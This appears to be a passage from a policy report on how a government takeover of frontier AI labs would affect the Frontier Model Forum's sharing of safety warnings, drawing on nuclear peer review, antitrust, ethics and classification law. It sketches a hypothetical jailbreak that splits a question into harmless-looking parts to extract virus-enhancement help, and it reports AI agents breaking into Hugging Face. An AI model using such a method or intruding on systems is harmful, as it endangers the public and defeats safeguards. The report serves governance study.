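The Chinese members are the most relevant to AI. China Huaneng's plant at Shidao Bay has an advanced gas-cooled reactor that uses pebble-shaped fuel, and American companies are also trying to build advanced reactors. Place told Gallier that INPO staff visit the site several times a year and helped with the move from construction to operation. A Chinese state company has therefore been getting regular safety advice at its plant from an American industry body while the two governments were in conflict over technology.

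INPO's strategy is to give WANO all its guidelines and event reports, but increasingly complicated US export controls have reduced what it shares.

The Fukushima accident in March 2011 exposed the limits of WANO. The plant's owner, the Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO), was a member, but peer review had not led it to protect the plant's backup power from a large tsunami. WANO works across dozens of countries with different regulators, and it has no equivalent of the American utilities' common insurer to punish a bad review. INPO has more staff and money for its work, and has spent the last few years helping WANO adopt a version of its system for monitoring plants between visits.

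In 2012 the Japanese government took majority control of TEPCO to keep the company from collapsing under the cost of the Fukushima accident. This is one of the closest parallels to a government taking over a frontier lab. TEPCO stayed in WANO. In 2022 American and Canadian chief nuclear officers toured Fukushima Daiichi, including one of its control rooms, during a forum that INPO held with the Japan Nuclear Safety Institute, a similar body that represents Japan's industry. If anything, TEPCO had more reason to let outsiders in at the time of the takeover, because few people in Japan trusted it to run a reactor.

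### Ukraine's plants leave the Moscow center

In March 2022, Russian troops seized Ukraine's Zaporizhzhia nuclear plant, the largest in Europe, and Rosatom later took over running it. Ukraine's state-owned operator, Energoatom, belonged to the Moscow center of the World Association of Nuclear Operators (WANO), alongside the Russian companies. Ukrainian plants had been in that center since 1989.

Energoatom applied to leave its previous center, and WANO's board moved it to the Paris center on March 31, five weeks after Russia's invasion began, according to Interfax-Ukraine's *World Association of Nuclear Operators transfers all Ukrainian NPPs to Paris Center* (2022). An official Ukrainian notice with the same title (2022) lists Zaporizhzhia's six reactors first among the plants that moved. WANO's board was thus still treating the plant as Energoatom's while Russian soldiers occupied it.

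The move was partly arranged before the war. Energoatom had agreed with the Paris and Moscow centers that Paris would handle all its peer reviews from 2022, according to World Nuclear News' *Energoatom to join WANO's Paris Centre from 2022*. The two centers had also jointly reviewed Ukraine's Rovno plant in 2017.

Chornobyl NPP, the organization that manages the closed Chernobyl plant, left the Moscow center too. It explained in *ChNPP changes its affiliation to the WANO Paris Centre* that Russian forces had seized the site and that the center had issued no statement condemning them. It stayed in WANO to keep exchanging experience with other operators.

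The Moscow center's silence is unsurprising, since the Russian state owns its largest members. The center failed the fourth test of survival, which is independence. A Forum with several members under American federal control would probably say as little about a federal lab's misconduct.

WANO as a whole held together better than its regional center. The Nuclear Energy Agency, an intergovernmental body, suspended Russia from May 11, 2022, according to Interfax-Ukraine's *Russia's membership in OECD Nuclear Energy Agency suspended*. WANO seems to have kept its Russian members, since INPO still counted four regional centers in January 2025. Place told Gallier that several utilities had switched to the Paris center because of the war. WANO could avoid choosing between expelling the Russians and losing the Ukrainians because its members could change inspectors without leaving.

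The war probably reduced candor within WANO. Energoatom, the Ukrainian operator, no longer has to show its weaknesses to reviewers from the Moscow center, but it and its Russian counterpart run reactors of the same Soviet design and have a great deal to learn from each other. A Forum that included labs under rival governments, or just a private lab in a dispute with a government that ran its competitors, might have to divide its members into similar groups and would then lose some of the most useful warnings.

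### China's Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance

The Chinese state has been involved in the country's Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance (AIIA) since the alliance began in 2017. Its members include most of China's leading technology companies and universities, according to New America's *Chinese AI Alliance Drafts Self-Discipline 'Joint Pledge'* (2019). Luong and Arnold (2021), in *China's Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance*, describe it as one of many industry alliances that the Chinese leadership set up to bring together local governments, academic institutions and companies.

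The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a state research institute, runs the alliance as its secretariat, and the academy's president, Yu Xiaohui, is the alliance's secretary-general. Wang Jiangping, who chairs the alliance's strategic committee, is a former vice minister of industry and information technology. SESEC (2026), a European project that monitors Chinese standards, lists Wang and a serving ministry official as attending the alliance's plenary meeting in February 2026. An executive of COFCO, a state-owned food company, also attended.

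The alliance's December 2024 safety commitments are the part of its work most like the Forum's. Seventeen companies signed them, according to AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?*. AGORA's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments* (2024) names Alibaba, Baidu, Huawei and Tencent among the signers. The companies promised to set up teams for safety and risk management, test their models rigorously, protect data and infrastructure, be more transparent, and support safety research.

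Western labs had already made similar promises. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) notes that Zhipu was the only Chinese frontier company to sign an earlier set of international commitments alongside OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Chinese companies were evidently more willing to make such promises through a body that their own government runs.

In July 2025 the academy and several partners, including Tsinghua University, released a broader framework in Shanghai that added international cooperation and the prevention of frontier AI risks. According to Secrss' *China Artificial Intelligence Security and Safety Commitments Framework* (2025), the academy planned to work with the signers to carry out the framework through disclosure, testing and verification. If it does so, the alliance will check its members in a way the Forum doesn't.

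None of these accounts mentions companies warning each other about jailbreaks or dangerous capabilities. The commitments cover each company's own conduct, and disclosure and testing would send information to the secretariat or the public. Companies may exchange such warnings privately, but there is no good evidence that they do.

The alliance is also limited evidence about state ownership, because the signers that AGORA names are not state-owned in the way that EDF is. The government influences the companies by regulating them and running the secretariat. The alliance therefore shows that a body can agree on practice and speak for an industry under close government direction, as the American railroad associations had already shown. It gives no reason to think that companies would admit their failures to each other there, and a lab that wanted to hide a problem from the ministry would be unlikely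 to disclose it to the ministry's research institute.

### Nuclear operators and frontier labs

*Voluntary Industry Initiatives in Frontier AI Governance* (Simpson, Ortega and Trager, 2025) draws lessons for the Forum from nuclear power and aviation, and concludes that voluntary safety work can play an important part in governing frontier AI. But the nuclear bodies have several advantages that would be hard for the Forum to copy.

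| | INPO | WANO | Frontier Model Forum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inspection by peers | Yes, with grades | Yes | No |
| Insurance | Premiums depend partly on grades | No common insurer | None |
| Regulator | One, with power to close plants | A different one in each country | None with comparable power |
| Technology | A few designs, mostly bought from vendors | More varied | Each lab's own, and mostly secret |
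| Harm from one member's accident | Falls on all | Falls on all | Falls on some |

The difference in technology may matter most. Most utilities buy their reactors, so an inspector who tells a competitor how a plant maintains its pumps gives away very little. A frontier lab sells models it designed itself, and an inspector from another lab might see how it trains them. The oil spill commission thought drilling companies would have this problem, because their technology varied more than the utilities' did and they guarded it from each other.

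INPO is now running into the problem itself. Dozens of companies, many from Silicon Valley, want to build new kinds of reactor. Camacho found that only one of the nine in an Energy Department pilot program had joined INPO's program for suppliers. An adviser to Aalo Atomics, one of the other eight, said it was too early to commit. Place told Gallier that the developers understandably want to protect their intellectual property, and that INPO was drawing up nondisclosure agreements so it could talk to them.

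These reactor vendors are a better guide than the old utilities to how AI labs would react to peer review, because they compete on design and have never experienced an accident. But most of them don't have a working reactor yet, so INPO has little to inspect and they have little to gain from its reviews. Another seven vendors had signed nondisclosure agreements with INPO by April 2026, and some may join once they have plants to run.

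The Forum does share some features with INPO. Neither lobbies, and INPO thinks that promoting nuclear power would damage its credibility. The oil spill commission rejected the American Petroleum Institute as a home for a safety body because of the institute's long record of lobbying against regulation. Frontier models also resemble each other in at least one useful way, since a trick that defeats one lab's safeguards may work on another's.

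The planned Standards Authority for Frontier AI and the auditors promised under the White House accord could supply some of the missing outside inspection. Insurance is further off and might do less for state-owned labs, because a lab that could pass its losses on to the Treasury would have less reason than a private utility to keep its premiums low.

The incidents of 2026 may have given the labs some sense that one company's failure can hurt the others. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, the accord and the federal task force put pressure on companies that had nothing to do with the break-in. But when the government restricted Anthropic's Fable 5 over a possible way around its safeguards, the restriction affected only Anthropic's product, and a competitor might even have gained customers. The Forum's members have good reason to fear an accident big enough to bring regulation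 on all of them, but not yet much reason to fear each other's smaller failures.

A government takeover of one lab wouldn't necessarily remove the other labs' fear that an accident there would damage trust in them too. The explosion of the state-owned Soviet reactor at Chernobyl made people afraid of private reactors in countries that had no say in how the Soviet Union ran its plants. The private operators responded by founding an association with the Soviet operator, because they could not make their own reactors look safe without knowing what was happening in Soviet ones.

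## Competition law, ethics rules and secrecy after a takeover

A private lab that wanted to keep exchanging warnings with a federal one would first need legal advice on antitrust law, the ethics rules for federal employees and the rules on government secrets. A takeover would loosen antitrust law for the labs the government owned, but not for those that stayed private. The ethics and secrecy rules would mostly get tighter.

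### Why sharing is risky now

Section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890 prohibits agreements that restrain trade. Felstead (2026), in *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations*, explains that courts condemn a few kinds of agreement, such as price fixing, as illegal per se, without considering the companies' reasons. They judge most others under the rule of reason, which weighs the benefits to competition against the harm.

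Competitors can break the law by exchanging information even if they don't agree on prices, as a 1921 ruling against hardwood manufacturers showed. The labs run a similar risk because a safety warning can also reveal how capable an unreleased model is. In a longer 2025 paper, Felstead points out that access to an unreleased model may let a competitor infer market-sensitive information. When OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models that year, they used only publicly released ones, and he suspects that fear of regulators was one reason.

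If members kept to the Forum's nine permitted uses, a court applying the rule of reason would probably accept the information exchange, because learning about a jailbreak gives a company no power over prices.

Agreeing to hold back a product is much riskier. Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, argues that a court could treat a joint pause in development as a limit on output, which is usually illegal per se. The features that would make a pause work, such as firm commitments and consequences for cheating, would also help prove an unlawful agreement. Safety would be a weak defense, since the Supreme Court in 1978 rejected an engineering society's claim that its ban on competitive bidding protected the public from dangerous work.

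In September 2026 four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google, alleging that they had agreed to slow the improvement of competing products. *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) describes a complaint that relies almost entirely on public statements. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had written that some safety conversations would need a narrow antitrust waiver. Two days later Sam Altman said OpenAI did not intend to wait for one, and OpenAI's policy chief confirmed that the company had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks. The plaintiffs treat the request for a waiver as proof that the companies knew they were coordinating. A lab's lawyers might now worry about even asking in public whether a conversation is legal.

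Competition law already affects what the Forum's members discuss. In April 2026 Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* reported that the three companies were using the Forum to detect adversarial distillation, the copying of a model through its answers. But Chris Meserole, the Forum's executive director, has testified that members took a "fairly conservative approach" even to talking about how to identify it, and had not discussed how to counter it. Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration*, which quotes him, comes from advocates who had worked on a proposal for an antitrust exemption. Rivalry probably keeps the labs quiet too, as the article concedes.

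### The shelter for research and standards

The National Cooperative Research and Production Act gives joint ventures partial protection. Courts must judge a qualifying venture under the rule of reason. If its members notify the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) within 90 days of signing their agreement, a plaintiff who wins can normally recover only actual damages, not three times that amount.

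Felstead thinks well-drafted safety work could qualify, because the Act's definition of a joint venture includes testing and the exchange of research information. The Just Security article is more doubtful, on the grounds that AI research moves too quickly for formal contracts. Both may be right, since the Forum's members could file notice of its standing agreement, but researchers who compare notes informally would have no agreement to file.

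The Act excludes agreements to restrict output, so it wouldn't protect a joint pause. It covers organizations that write voluntary standards only if their procedures are open and balanced and include a right of appeal. The Forum's briefs come from a closed group of six companies, so they probably don't qualify. The planned Standards Authority for Frontier AI might qualify if its founders give it such procedures.

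The Justice Department and the FTC withdrew their guidelines on collaboration between competitors in December 2024. On February 23, 2026, they asked for public input on a replacement but did not offer a draft, according to *DOJ and FTC Seek Public Input on New Competitor Collaboration Guidance*. A company can ask the Justice Department to review a particular plan, but an answer often takes months.

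Antitrust specialists mostly want better guidance, not a special exemption. For *AI & Antitrust* (2026), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce asked a group of them about agreements to slow the release of new capabilities, and nearly all opposed a tailor-made law. One warned that industries have long set anticompetitive standards "under color of safety justifications". Miller also argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that existing law leaves the labs more room to coordinate than the debate suggests.

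The labs have gone beyond asking for guidance and approached Congress and regulators about a broad antitrust exemption that would let them coordinate a slowdown, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. Andrew Ferguson, the FTC's chairman, doubted the companies' sincerity, Law360 reported in *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*. Hanley and Rao (2026) call the request "a ruse" in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*.

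A narrower proposal has some support in both parties. Gold (2026), in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*, reported that senators had secured a limited exemption in the annual defense bill earlier in the year. In July, Senators Adam Schiff and Jim Banks introduced a separate bill, the U.S. Senate's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026). It would protect companies that share information about listed AI dangers in good faith. Companies could also agree to delay a model if they first told the Justice Department the danger and the scope of the restriction. A company claiming the exemption would have to prove that it acted exclusively for safety. Companies that received information would need internal controls to prevent its use for other purposes. The Forum's agreement already has a similar rule.

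### One owner cannot conspire with itself

This applies only to separate companies, because section 1 requires an agreement between at least two parties. In *Copperweld Corp. v. Independence Tube Corp.* (1984), the Supreme Court ruled that a parent company and its wholly owned subsidiary count as a single party.

Copperweld bought Regal Tube, a maker of steel tubing. When a former Regal executive started a competing business, Copperweld wrote to the company that was going to build his tube mill, and the company backed out. He sued, and a jury found that Copperweld and Regal had conspired against him. The Supreme Court reversed the verdict, five to three. Chief Justice Warren Burger compared a parent and its subsidiary to a team of horses with a single driver. Their interests are not separate, so an agreement between them does not reduce competition.

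If the Treasury bought all of OpenAI and Anthropic and ran them together, the two could probably share anything without violating section 1 of the Sherman Act. This would be even clearer if they merged. In either case, they would not need the Forum's legal arrangements to share information with each other, as the argument that the Forum would end assumes.

Milder forms of control, such as a 5 percent stake, would not have this effect, because *Copperweld* decided only the case of full ownership. A government might also buy several labs and tell them to keep competing. In *American Needle v. National Football League* (2010), the Court held that the league's 32 teams were legally capable of conspiring through the company they jointly owned to license their logos, because each was still a separate business with its own interests. Labs with separate boards, budgets and products might resemble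 those teams more than they resemble Copperweld and its subsidiary Regal.

Conservatorship is harder to classify. Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac shared a conservator but had different shareholders, and in 2025 their executives still feared accusations of collusion. Lawyers for labs in conservatorship would probably be just as cautious.

### Federal bodies and the Sherman Act

A lab inside the government might escape the Sherman Act altogether. When the Postal Service ended its contract with Flamingo Industries, which made its mail sacks, Flamingo sued, alleging an attempt to create a monopoly in mail sacks. The Supreme Court unanimously rejected the antitrust claims in *United States Postal Service v. Flamingo Industries* (2004).

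The Act applies to a "person", and the Court had held decades earlier that the United States is not one. Because Congress had made the Postal Service an independent establishment of the executive branch, with public duties and powers, it was part of the United States under the Act, even though Congress had allowed people to sue it.

A lab that became part of the Commerce Department would have the same protection, but one that became a government corporation might not. Justice Anthony Kennedy noted that the Court would have faced a different question if Congress had made the Postal Service a federal corporation, and he left that question open. The *Lebron* test wouldn't answer it, because courts use it to decide when a corporation must respect constitutional rights.

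Congress can also remove a federal body's protection from antitrust law. In 2006 it made the Postal Service subject to that law for products, such as parcel delivery, that it sells in competition with private companies. If a federal lab sold a chatbot, Meta and Google would surely ask Congress to apply antitrust law to it too.

The private members of a partly nationalized Forum would gain very little antitrust protection. They would still be separate companies, and a federally controlled lab's participation would not make an agreement among them lawful. The Supreme Court addressed this issue in *United States v. Socony-Vacuum Oil Co.* (1940), after oil companies had jointly bought surplus gasoline to support its price. The companies said officials had known about their program, which had grown out of the National Recovery Administration. The Court held that official knowledge or approval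 gave no immunity, because only Congress could grant it.

Under the ruling, the White House's encouragement would not protect the accord's six signers if they used their regular meetings to agree to delay their models. A binding law would protect them, as Felstead points out, because obeying it is not a conspiracy. Informal state control therefore leaves the labs most exposed to antitrust liability, since officials may press them to act together without giving them a legal defense.

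The Schiff–Banks bill also might not cover every exchange in a mixed Forum. It protects agreements among two or more "non-Federal entities", a term it borrows from the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015. A warning from Anthropic to Google would qualify. A lab inside a federal department would be a federal entity, so an exchange between that lab and one private lab would seem to fall outside the exemption.

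The Forum's list of permitted uses for shared information would matter more if one of its members were federal. If a private lab used a competitor's warning to time its own release, the competitor could threaten an antitrust suit. A federal lab that did the same might be immune, so only the Forum's contract would restrain it. The private labs would want a clause letting them enforce that contract in court, and they might still tell the federal lab less.

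### Government-sponsored agreements under section 708

Washington already has a way to let competitors cooperate without taking them over. Section 708 of the Defense Production Act allows "voluntary agreements" among companies, but the government has to start the process. The U.S. Code's *Voluntary agreements and plans of action for preparedness programs* sets out the procedure, which has several steps:

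1. The president, or a Senate-confirmed official acting for the president, finds that conditions may pose a direct threat to national defense or its preparedness programs.
2. That official gets the attorney general's approval to consult the companies. The attorney general first consults the FTC's chairman.
3. The sponsoring agency issues rules for developing agreements. It announces the meetings, chairs them and keeps a transcript. The meetings are open unless the agency has legal grounds to close them.
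4. The sponsor certifies that the agreement is necessary, and the attorney general finds that no less anticompetitive arrangement would do the job.
5. The Justice Department and the FTC monitor what the companies do. The agreement expires after five years unless the government renews it.

A participant sued under state or federal antitrust law can then use the agreement as a defense. It must show that it followed the agreement and the rules, and the defense fails if the participant's purpose was to break antitrust law. According to the law firm White & Case (2020), the original Act gave broader protection, with sweeping immunity for anything a company did at the president's request under such an agreement.

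The government used section 708 during the COVID-19 pandemic. According to the Congressional Research Service, President Trump authorized the secretary of health and human services to arrange agreements for expanding the production and distribution of medical supplies. The Federal Emergency Management Agency drafted an agreement and put it into effect in August 2020. It let manufacturers and distributors discuss, with officials present, who would supply scarce protective equipment and where.

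More recent uses involve heavy industry. The Justice Department has approved agreements for a consortium of nuclear fuel companies, covering work from uranium mining to reprocessing. In June 2026 Trump invoked the section for munitions makers. Michael Cadenazzi, the Pentagon official in charge of industrial policy, had pushed for this for nine months and said it would let the companies "essentially collude" about production problems (Roque, 2026, *Pentagon aims to sidestep potential 'collusion' through Defense Production Act*).

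An AI agreement of this kind could let the labs discuss how to stop distillation, a topic they have so far avoided. It might also cover a coordinated delay, if the attorney general approved one. The Commerce Department, which houses CAISI, would be a plausible sponsor. Ferguson's doubts about the labs' motives might be an obstacle, because the attorney general would have to consult him.

Under section 708, however, the labs would have to speak in front of the government, which they don't have to do in the Forum's own channel. An official would chair the meeting, and antitrust enforcers could monitor what happened afterwards. The labs could discuss common defenses in that setting more easily than they could admit that a new model had behaved alarmingly.

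### Lab staff as federal officials

If lab researchers became federal employees in the executive branch, 18 U.S.C. 208, a criminal conflict-of-interest statute, would bar them from taking part personally and substantially in official matters that would affect their own financial interests. The ban also covers matters that would affect the financial interests of their spouses, their minor children and any outside organization they serve as an officer, director or employee. It is broader than the Lever Act's clause on government contracts, which made many businessmen resign in 1917.

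A researcher's shares could create a conflict of interest as soon as the government took over her lab. If Anthropic became part of a government department, a researcher who had come from Google and still held a large block of its stock might be unable to help decide whether to warn Google about a serious flaw, because the decision could affect the stock's value. She could sell the stock, step aside or ask for a waiver. She could normally still do general safety research, since conflict-of-interest law concerns matters that focus on particular companies or a small class of them.

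Each member lab supplies a director to the Forum's board, and the federal conflict-of-interest statute treats an organization's financial interests as its directors' own. In 1996 the Justice Department concluded that federal employees therefore generally could not serve on an outside nonprofit's board as part of their official work without a waiver or a law allowing it. Under that reading, a director from a federal lab could hardly have discussed his agency's payments to the Forum.

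In 2013 the Office of Government Ethics removed most of the conflict-of-interest obstacle to federal employees serving on nonprofit boards. Its exemption allows an employee to take part in matters that affect a nonprofit's finances if he serves as its officer, director or trustee solely in his official capacity. The exemption seems to cover the Forum, which is a nonprofit, although a business league rather than a charity. The employee's agency would still have to assign him to the board. It could also withdraw him, which would be the government's easiest way to silence its director without breaking any rule.

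A separate statute, 18 U.S.C. 205, bars federal employees from representing outside groups before the government except as part of their official duties. A federal employee serving as a Forum director could not sign a Forum letter criticizing NIST just because the other five members wanted him to. The ethics rules would let him attend meetings but make it hard for him to speak for the Forum.

How these rules apply depends on who employs the staff. Researchers absorbed into a department would be federal employees. Those at a government corporation might be too, depending on the law that created it. The staff of a lab in conservatorship would probably remain private employees, as Fannie Mae's did. A government that wanted to keep the Forum's meetings simple would therefore have some reason to prefer conservatorship.

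### When advice becomes a public meeting

The Federal Advisory Committee Act of 1972 applies to groups that an agency or the president sets up, or uses, to get advice. Such a group must have a charter and a balanced membership, announce its meetings, generally open them to the public, keep minutes and make its documents available. A federal official must attend its meetings. The group can close a session to protect classified information or trade secrets, but must justify doing so.

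The Forum could not exchange jailbreaks under the conditions of the Federal Advisory Committee Act, but they don't currently apply to it because it is a private group that sometimes gives the government its opinion. In *Public Citizen v. Department of Justice* (1989), the Supreme Court held that the Act did not cover an American Bar Association committee that the Justice Department regularly consulted about possible judges. The Court thought Congress could not have meant to cover every private group an agency consults.

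A takeover could change the answer, because courts ask whether officials manage or control the group, and a Forum with four federal directors out of six would be hard to describe as independent. Warnings that labs send each other would probably still fall outside the Act, because they are not advice to the government. But if the Forum recommended a federal standard for testing models, it might have to do so in an open meeting.

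The Federal Advisory Committee Act would exempt a Forum made up entirely of full-time federal employees, so it would most burden a Forum that mixed federal employees with others. Under the Code of Federal Regulations, the Act also doesn't apply to properly conducted consultations and activities under section 708 of the Defense Production Act. Committees that the Office of the Director of National Intelligence sets up or uses are exempt too, if the director decides that national security makes compliance impossible.

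That exception could matter in practice because the director helps lead the Super Intelligence Force. Rugaber and colleagues reported that, after the September accord, Trump suggested naming a committee of about ten people to "watch over the whole enterprise". The Act could apply to that committee if it included outsiders and advised the president. If it were placed under the director's authority, it might do the same work without a public meeting or published minutes.

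### Secrecy and the Forum's three categories

The government can't normally classify what a private lab discovers with its own money. Executive Order 13526 (2009) allows officials to classify only information that the government owns, controls or produces, or that others produce for it. A takeover would therefore give officials a new power to classify the labs' research. This power would clearly cover a lab inside a department and probably a government corporation, but it is arguable whether it would cover a lab in conservatorship.

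Nuclear weapons design is an exception to the normal rule because the Atomic Energy Act treats information about it as secret from the moment someone creates it. The government has long maintained that this includes private work, so if a private lab's model produced a working design, the lab could already be holding secret data. No equivalent law covers biology.

The order's list of subjects that officials may classify overlaps with the Forum's three categories of information.

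**Vulnerabilities.** The list includes "vulnerabilities or capabilities of systems" that bear on national security. A jailbreak for a model that the military used would easily qualify. Even if some officials wanted other companies to repair their models, an intelligence agency might want to keep a jailbreak secret because it worked on a Chinese model. The government has faced this choice with software. According to press reports, the National Security Agency exploited a flaw in Windows for years and told Microsoft only after hackers had stolen the tool it used. Criminals then used the tool in the WannaCry attacks of May 2017. The government has a formal process for deciding which software flaws to disclose, and a state lab would need something similar for jailbreaks.

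A federal lab might learn more about who was trying to steal its models, because intelligence agencies would have more reason to tell it. It could often pass on suspicious accounts and network addresses without revealing how the government had found them, but the attackers' identity would be more likely to stay secret. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 already gives private companies some protection when they share technical signs of an attack. That protection lapses on December 11, 2026, unless Congress renews it, according to DiMolfetta (2026), in *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization*.

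Secrecy would probably do the most damage to the sharing of information about capabilities of concern. The order's list also includes the development of weapons of mass destruction. If a foreign government saw a report that a state model could help design a pathogen, it would learn both that such help was possible and how far the American program had got. Officials would have little reason to tell a private lab unless its own models were close to doing the same.

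The order forbids classifying information to hide mistakes, avoid embarrassment or restrain competition, so in principle a state lab could not keep a failed safeguard secret merely because it looked bad. But outsiders would have trouble proving that motive, since a failed safeguard is usually a security weakness as well.

Only people with security clearances could receive information that officials had classified. A recipient must pass a background check, sign a nondisclosure agreement and have an official reason to know the particular secret. With rare exceptions, recipients must also be American citizens. This is a problem for AI companies, which employ many foreign researchers, and Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London. The Forum's own staff would also need clearances, or the labs would have to exchange secrets without involving them.

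The Trade Secrets Act, 18 U.S.C. 1905, makes it a crime for federal employees to disclose companies' confidential business information without legal authorization, punishable by up to a year in prison and dismissal. If Google sent a confidential warning to a lab that had become part of a federal department, the researchers there could not pass it to Meta without such authorization. This might reassure Google, since breaching the Forum's contract carries no prison sentence.

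But the Act mainly prevents information from leaving the government. It would not reliably keep Google's warning from CAISI or the Super Intelligence Force, which a private lab might fear more than it feared Meta. Freedom of Information Act requests would be less of a worry, because that law exempts trade secrets, confidential business information and classified documents.

### A dangerous biological finding

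Suppose a lab's testers find that splitting a question into harmless-looking parts gets its newest model to give detailed help with making a virus more dangerous. They find that the method also works on two competitors' public models. The lab now has both a vulnerability (the method) and a capability of concern (the quality of its own model's help) to disclose.

| Whom could the lab tell? | Private company | Government corporation | Part of a department |
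|---|---|---|---|
| Other Forum members | Yes, under the agreement | Probably, unless the finding is secret | Only with official approval, and only cleared staff if it is secret |
| Labs outside the Forum | Yes, but without the agreement's protection | With its management's approval | Only with official approval |
| CAISI | Yes, if it chooses | Yes, and its owner could require it | Yes, and its superiors could require it |
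| An outside virologist | Yes, under a nondisclosure agreement | Yes, unless the finding is secret | Only a cleared one, if it is secret |
| The public | Mostly a matter of its own judgment | Unlikely before a repair | Only after official review |

As a private company, the lab could send the method to the other five members the same day. The antitrust risk would be small, since all of them need the repair and none would learn anything about prices. The lab would probably describe the model's answers only in general terms, because the details could help an attacker and show competitors how good the model was. Export controls might restrict what it sent to foreign researchers. SpaceXAI is not a Forum member, so the lab would have to approach it directly. The lab might hesitate to tell the government, because Anthropic's Fable 5 was restricted after a similar warning.

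If the lab were a government corporation, its ownership would not automatically stop its testers from warning everyone the same day, but someone would have to consider whether the finding was secret. An employee without the power to classify information must protect anything that seems to need classification and send it to an agency that has that power. The agency then has 30 days to decide. A competitor's model might give out the same dangerous help throughout that month. A sensible government would agree in advance that its labs could share methods immediately and submit only the details of the model's answers for review.

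Inside a department, the researchers would be federal employees and the finding would belong to the government. Ethics rules bar federal employees from using unpublished government information to benefit private interests without authorization, so the researchers would need permission to tell a private company. If officials classified the method, the department could still send other labs an unclassified filter that blocked questions of that kind. The labs would have to install it without knowing its purpose or how to tell whether a slightly different question would get past it.

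The restrictions would be lighter in the other direction. A private lab that made the same discovery could tell the department's researchers immediately, though they might already know about it and be unable to say so.

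## Whether a safety body has a role once rival labs merge

If all six members of the Frontier Model Forum became one government department, the researchers who found the dangerous virus method could warn every colleague with the right clearance the same afternoon. Antitrust law would not get in the way, because collusion requires separate parties. The history of British coal and steel suggests that the Forum would then decline, because the main association in each industry lost its work once the state merged the companies.

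A merger would put formerly separate labs under one management, whoever owned them. It would probably be incomplete, because bringing in every developer that mattered would be hard. Those left outside would still find flaws and need warnings.

### Who would do the Forum's work

A full merger of the Forum's members would almost certainly close it, because the one remaining member would have nobody to share information with and the board would have a single director. The Forum could survive a partial merger. The partial case below assumes that the government merges Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, the three labs planning the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, and leaves Amazon, Meta and Microsoft alone.

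| Function | All six members merge | Only the leading three merge |
|---|---|---|
| Sharing information | The program's managers | Managers inside the program, the Forum outside it, and perhaps CAISI between them |
| Agreeing on practice | The program's director | The director for the program, the Forum or a standards body for the other companies |
| Funding research | The program's budget, federal science agencies and philanthropies | The same, plus the remaining companies |
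| Checking members | Inspectors from elsewhere in government, if Congress provides them | The same for the program, hired auditors for the companies |
| Speaking for members | The head of the program, with White House approval | The head of the program and, separately, the Forum |

Merging the labs into one program would not automatically lead their staff to share information. General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, limited most people to what their own jobs required them to know. He tolerated freer discussion at Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the atomic bomb, because its director, J. Robert Oppenheimer, insisted that the physicists needed it. A government that merged the labs to keep their secrets from China would be tempted to impose similar limits. Testers might then learn less about other teams' discoveries than they had through the Forum.

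One director could set a single safety policy for all the merged labs. When the labs were separate, a company with loose rules had to explain why a competitor's were stricter. A director under pressure to move quickly might choose the loosest of the old rules, and critics would no longer have a stricter lab to point to.

A full merger would probably disrupt grants least, since the AI Safety Fund has already changed hands once and philanthropies gave some of its money. The Forum never checked its member labs, so closing it would not reduce oversight. The merger would still leave a gap, because the state would both run and regulate the most dangerous systems.

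### The labs left outside

Even a merger of all six members would leave out SpaceXAI, every lab in China, and the developers of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. The American program would want warnings from some of these developers but would be reluctant to send them any.

Some companies outside the leading labs have begun to organize. In August 2026 the Open Secure AI Alliance, a group that includes Nvidia, announced plans for a Shared AI Findings Exchange, as Muncaster (2026) reported in *NVIDIA Group Proposes SAFE Initiative for Agentic Threat Intel Sharing*. Meta and the smaller developers might prefer an exchange like that to what remained of the Forum, or the two might merge. Either way, a body would be doing the Forum's work for members without the strongest models.

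A merged program would need enormous computing power, and unless the government built its own data centers, the program would rent much of that power from Amazon, Microsoft and Google. Those companies' security staff would see attempts to break in, so the program could hardly refuse to discuss threats with them. But it could do that under an ordinary supply contract, without joining a safety body.

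A closed exchange works less well for open-weight models. Once thousands of people have copied a model, its developer can't repair all the copies, and a confidential warning would reach only the developer. The people running the copies would need a public notice, which a secret program would be slow to approve.

### The case for one program

Leopold Aschenbrenner argues for a government project partly on safety grounds. He expects a short period in which AI systems do most AI research and progress becomes extremely fast. If the United States had a comfortable lead over China by then, it could use a few months of that lead to catch up on safety work that had fallen behind. Companies racing each other would find this very difficult, because every month of delay gives customers to a competitor.

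In their Forethought note, Hadshar and Davidson agree that a single project would mean less racing between Western developers. They think the reduction might be modest, since regulation could also slow several separate projects. They add that a government that had justified the merger as necessary to beat China might find it politically awkward to stop at the crucial moment.

A simpler argument for having fewer projects is that each one is another chance for somebody to build a system that nobody can control, and the least careful lab may affect the risk more than the average one. A merger removes the least careful lab if it is included. But it does nothing about careless developers outside the program, and it makes everyone's safety depend on one management, which could itself be careless.

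No government has merged its AI labs, so nobody can settle this debate with evidence. Hadshar and Davidson lean against centralizing, but they think how well either arrangement is run matters much more than whether there is one project or several. That seems right, and it makes the design of the internal safeguards more important than whether the Forum survives in name.

### What rivals find out about each other

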